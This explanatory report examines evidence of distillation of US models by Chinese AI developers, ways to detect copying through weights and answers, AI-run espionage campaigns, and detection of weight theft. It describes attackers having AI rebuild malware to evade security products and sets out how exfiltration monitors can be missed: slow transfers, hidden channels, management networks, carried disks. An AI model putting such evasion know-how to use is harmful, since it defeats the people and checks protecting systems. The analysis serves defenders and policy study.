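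In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven companies and gave totals for five of them:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
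| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

If "May to July" means three full months, DeepSeek was more active per day than Moonshot during the periods Anthropic counted, despite its lower total.

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure, but copying did not necessarily grow twelvefold, because Anthropic may have become better at finding it. The companies also used Claude in different ways. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean data it had already collected. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training.

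The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, show how copying can bypass a developer's account checks. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that buying conversations is hard to stop because they may come from legitimate accounts.

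Identifying the company behind the copying is less certain than detecting the copying itself. Some accounts in the networks that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared network is weak evidence of who is behind a request. Details that point to named employees are much stronger evidence, but Anthropic did not publish them with its accusations. Anthropic also competes with these companies and, as a memo from Fudan University (2026) points out, used its February announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

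### The government's case

The US government has made similar accusations, partly based on its own information. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

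The advisory lists GPT-5 among the American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. That cannot be right as written, because OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and, by the agencies' own account, R1 came out in early 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but a mistake in the central example is a reason to be careful with the rest of the advisory.

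The claim about Moonshot's Kimi K3 is also hard to check. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build it, and the agencies later repeated this. Fable 5 had come out only the month before Kimi K3, so its answers could have influenced only the last stages of training. According to Anthropic's September account, Moonshot's forwarded requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of models. The government may have other evidence, but *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers criticised the lack of evidence.

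### The replies, and how much distillation contributed

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies named in February had responded publicly by the time of publication. Alibaba, accused in June, had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's (2026) *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

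The Chinese government has answered more directly. Its commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

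The ministry's defence is about whether distillation is acceptable. How much it helped is a separate question, and the number of exchanges doesn't settle it. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges from February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It argues that even a third of this would exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1. An equal third would in fact be about 8 to 21 times as much. And DeepSeek's share was far below a third:

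(150,000 ÷ 16 million) × 150 to 400 billion ≈ 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens

That is less than the estimate for R1, if DeepSeek's exchanges were of average length. MiniMax had 13 million exchanges, so the comparison is stronger for it than under CNAS's equal split.

Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, called the gains from distillation "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company could not quantify them precisely. Isolating them would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that outsiders lack both the original data and the hundreds of millions of dollars this would cost.

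Comparing test scores doesn't establish whether a model was distilled from another. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming and worse on abstract puzzles. Distillation could produce this pattern, but so could a decision to concentrate on skills that customers pay for.

CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fierce market would hardly go to the trouble of distillation if it didn't help them. That is a good reason to think distillation helps, but not that it is the core of their work. Computing power clearly still matters to them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This doesn't show that distillation is unimportant, since a company also needs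 chips to train on the answers it collects.

### Comparing two models' weights

If someone copies a model and trains the copy a little further, most of its weights barely change. An investigator who has both files can therefore look for a match. One common measure is *cosine similarity*, which multiplies each weight in one model, *a*, by the corresponding weight in the other, *b*:

similarity = Σ(*aᵢ* × *bᵢ*) ÷ √(Σ*aᵢ*² × Σ*bᵢ*²)

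Identical weights score 1. Two unrelated sets of *n* random weights typically score within about 1 ÷ √*n* of zero, which is 0.0001 for 100 million weights. So a score of 0.9 is practically impossible by chance.

A high score shows that the two models are related, but not who copied whom. Many models, including Nous Research's Hermes 4.3, are built from Chinese open-weight models. Two models can closely match each other because both were legitimately built from the same open-weight model.

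A low score is less conclusive. Reordering a model's internal units doesn't have to change how it works, so the investigator has to line up the two models' units before comparing them. Models of different sizes or designs may have no corresponding weights to compare.

The test also does not detect distillation, because the new model learns from the old one's answers and develops its own weights. The test requires the weights of both models. Anthropic could compare its private weights with those of any published model, but nobody can test a stolen copy that stays on the thief's servers.

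### Comparing their answers

When the weights are not available, investigators can ask both models the same questions and compare the answers. They also need a baseline, which is how often unrelated models agree. Suppose unrelated models give the same answer to 30% of 1,000 questions, and the suspect agrees with the original on 36%. The standard error, a measure of chance variation, is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

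The gap of six points is about four times the standard error, so chance would produce it only about once in 50,000 tests. But if both developers used the same web pages or bought the same training data, their models might agree on 36% of the questions without any copying. Asking more questions makes the result more precise but doesn't rule out this explanation.

Kimi K3 shows how hard such results are to interpret. Soon after its release, a screenshot circulated of the model calling itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis showing that the model did so in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

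There are at least three possible explanations. Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers it took from Claude. It may have unknowingly used web pages or other data that contained Claude's conversations. Or some of the answers may have come from Claude itself. Anthropic later alleged that Moonshot was secretly forwarding customers' requests to Claude. Greenblatt published before Moonshot released the weights. Running the same test on the downloaded model would rule out the third explanation, but not the second.

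Resemblance can also pass through several models. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, reportedly used answers from Moonshot's older Kimi K2.5 as some of the early training data for its own model, Inkling. If Kimi K2.5 had picked up traits from Claude, Inkling could have acquired them too, although Thinking Machines never copied Claude.

Researchers can reliably measure such a test's error rate only on models whose training history they know, such as small models they distil themselves. Only the developers know the full history of the largest Chinese models, so outsiders cannot tell how often a test would wrongly flag one of them. A low error rate on small models may not apply to these larger ones, because large developers train on much more of the same public text.

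Published documents can be clearer evidence than either test. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other records that describe distillation. The Standard's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes one case from that review. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A project this small would hardly stand out in OpenAI's records, and it became known because the researchers wrote about it.

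### What attacks reveal about who has a capability

An AI developer can also learn who is using its model for harm, and sometimes for what purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude to carry out attacks with a high degree of autonomy. By September 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals. Free software now provides much of the structure for this method.

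In a newer case, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic attributes the group to Russian espionage and says the evidence fits public reports about a group known as Midnight Blizzard. The group stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out the system's design from it. It used AI at every stage, including to rebuild its malware when security products recognised it, while people mainly adjusted the AI's instructions.

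This is good evidence that the group could use a capable model for espionage, but not that it possessed one, since the group depended on accounts that Anthropic could close. The account of the case comes from Anthropic itself, but outside investigators can check parts of it because the company published some technical traces and Microsoft had described the group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi in July.

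Investigators who have only the victim's records may find malicious software, stolen passwords and the servers that received the data, but these don't normally identify the model the attackers used. Speed can be a clue that attackers used AI, but ordinary automated software can be fast too. In one criminal case, attackers took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work.

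Investigators used to rely partly on the skill an attack required to guess who was responsible. Anthropic no longer considers this method reliable, because lone criminals with AI can now run campaigns that once needed a skilled team. Account details can also point to the wrong person. One attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks, so the account used in the attacks belonged to the victim.

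Anthropic can directly observe misuse only of its own model, Claude. One group of fake dating apps used models from several companies for different tasks, and Anthropic could observe the use of the other companies' models only indirectly. In a case involving virus research, the operator of an AI platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

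Developers can see even less of how open-weight models are used. When Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse the July 2026 attack, the model's developer, Z.ai, could not see the prompts. Z.ai could not have seen an attacker's prompts either, if the attacker had run the model the same way. Published counts of AI misuse therefore depend more on which companies look for it than on how common it is.

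### Detecting the theft of weights

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights has to move a very large file. They can't memorize a terabyte of numbers or explain it over the phone, as they could with an idea. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank study that consulted 21 security experts, considers this an advantage for defenders.

At one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes:

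8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

A data centre that answers customers in text normally sends out little data compared with the size of a large model's weights. A 500-word answer is about 3 kilobytes, so a terabyte of weights is as much data as more than 300 million answers. An operator could set a limit on outgoing data and investigate anything above it. The limit has to cover total volume as well as sudden peaks, because a terabyte sent over three months averages only about one megabit per second.

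Monitoring a network for large transfers works best where such transfers are unusual. Developers regularly copy weights between their own sites and to cloud companies, so a large file on those connections is normal. IAPS also warns that stolen weights could leave through hidden channels or through the separate networks that staff use to manage equipment. A monitor on the main connection would miss both, as well as a disk that someone carries out of the building. Even if the monitor detects a theft, the alarm may come after the weights have left.

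No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has occurred. IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical American networks for months or years, and that most AI companies do not have to report breaches. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged the attacker was acting alone. IAPS does not describe that breach as a theft of weights.

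### What each kind of evidence misses

| What happened | Developer's records | Tests of the resulting model | Evidence from attacks or publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation through fraudulent accounts | Often visible, if the developer can link the accounts | Answers may be alike, but the cause is unclear | Sometimes a paper or patent |
| Distillation from bought conversations | Only the original customers' requests | Answers may be alike, but the cause is unclear | Sometimes a seller's records |
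| Theft of weights, then publication | Perhaps traces of the transfer | A strong match, if the original developer compares the files | The published model itself |
| Theft of weights, then private use | Perhaps traces of the transfer | Nothing to test | Only if someone investigates an attack, and then rarely the model's identity |
| Misuse through an account | Prompts and account details | No new model | Malicious software and other traces |
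| Misuse of an open-weight model on private hardware | Nothing | No new model | Malicious software and other traces, but rarely the model's identity |

Private use of stolen weights offers the fewest chances of detection, mostly during the theft itself. After that, the thief needs only a dozen or so chips to run one copy, and a site that small doesn't look distinctive from outside. An intelligence agency might still learn of the theft from a human source. For everyone else, the only evidence may be the victim's logs, and the victim decides whether to publish them.
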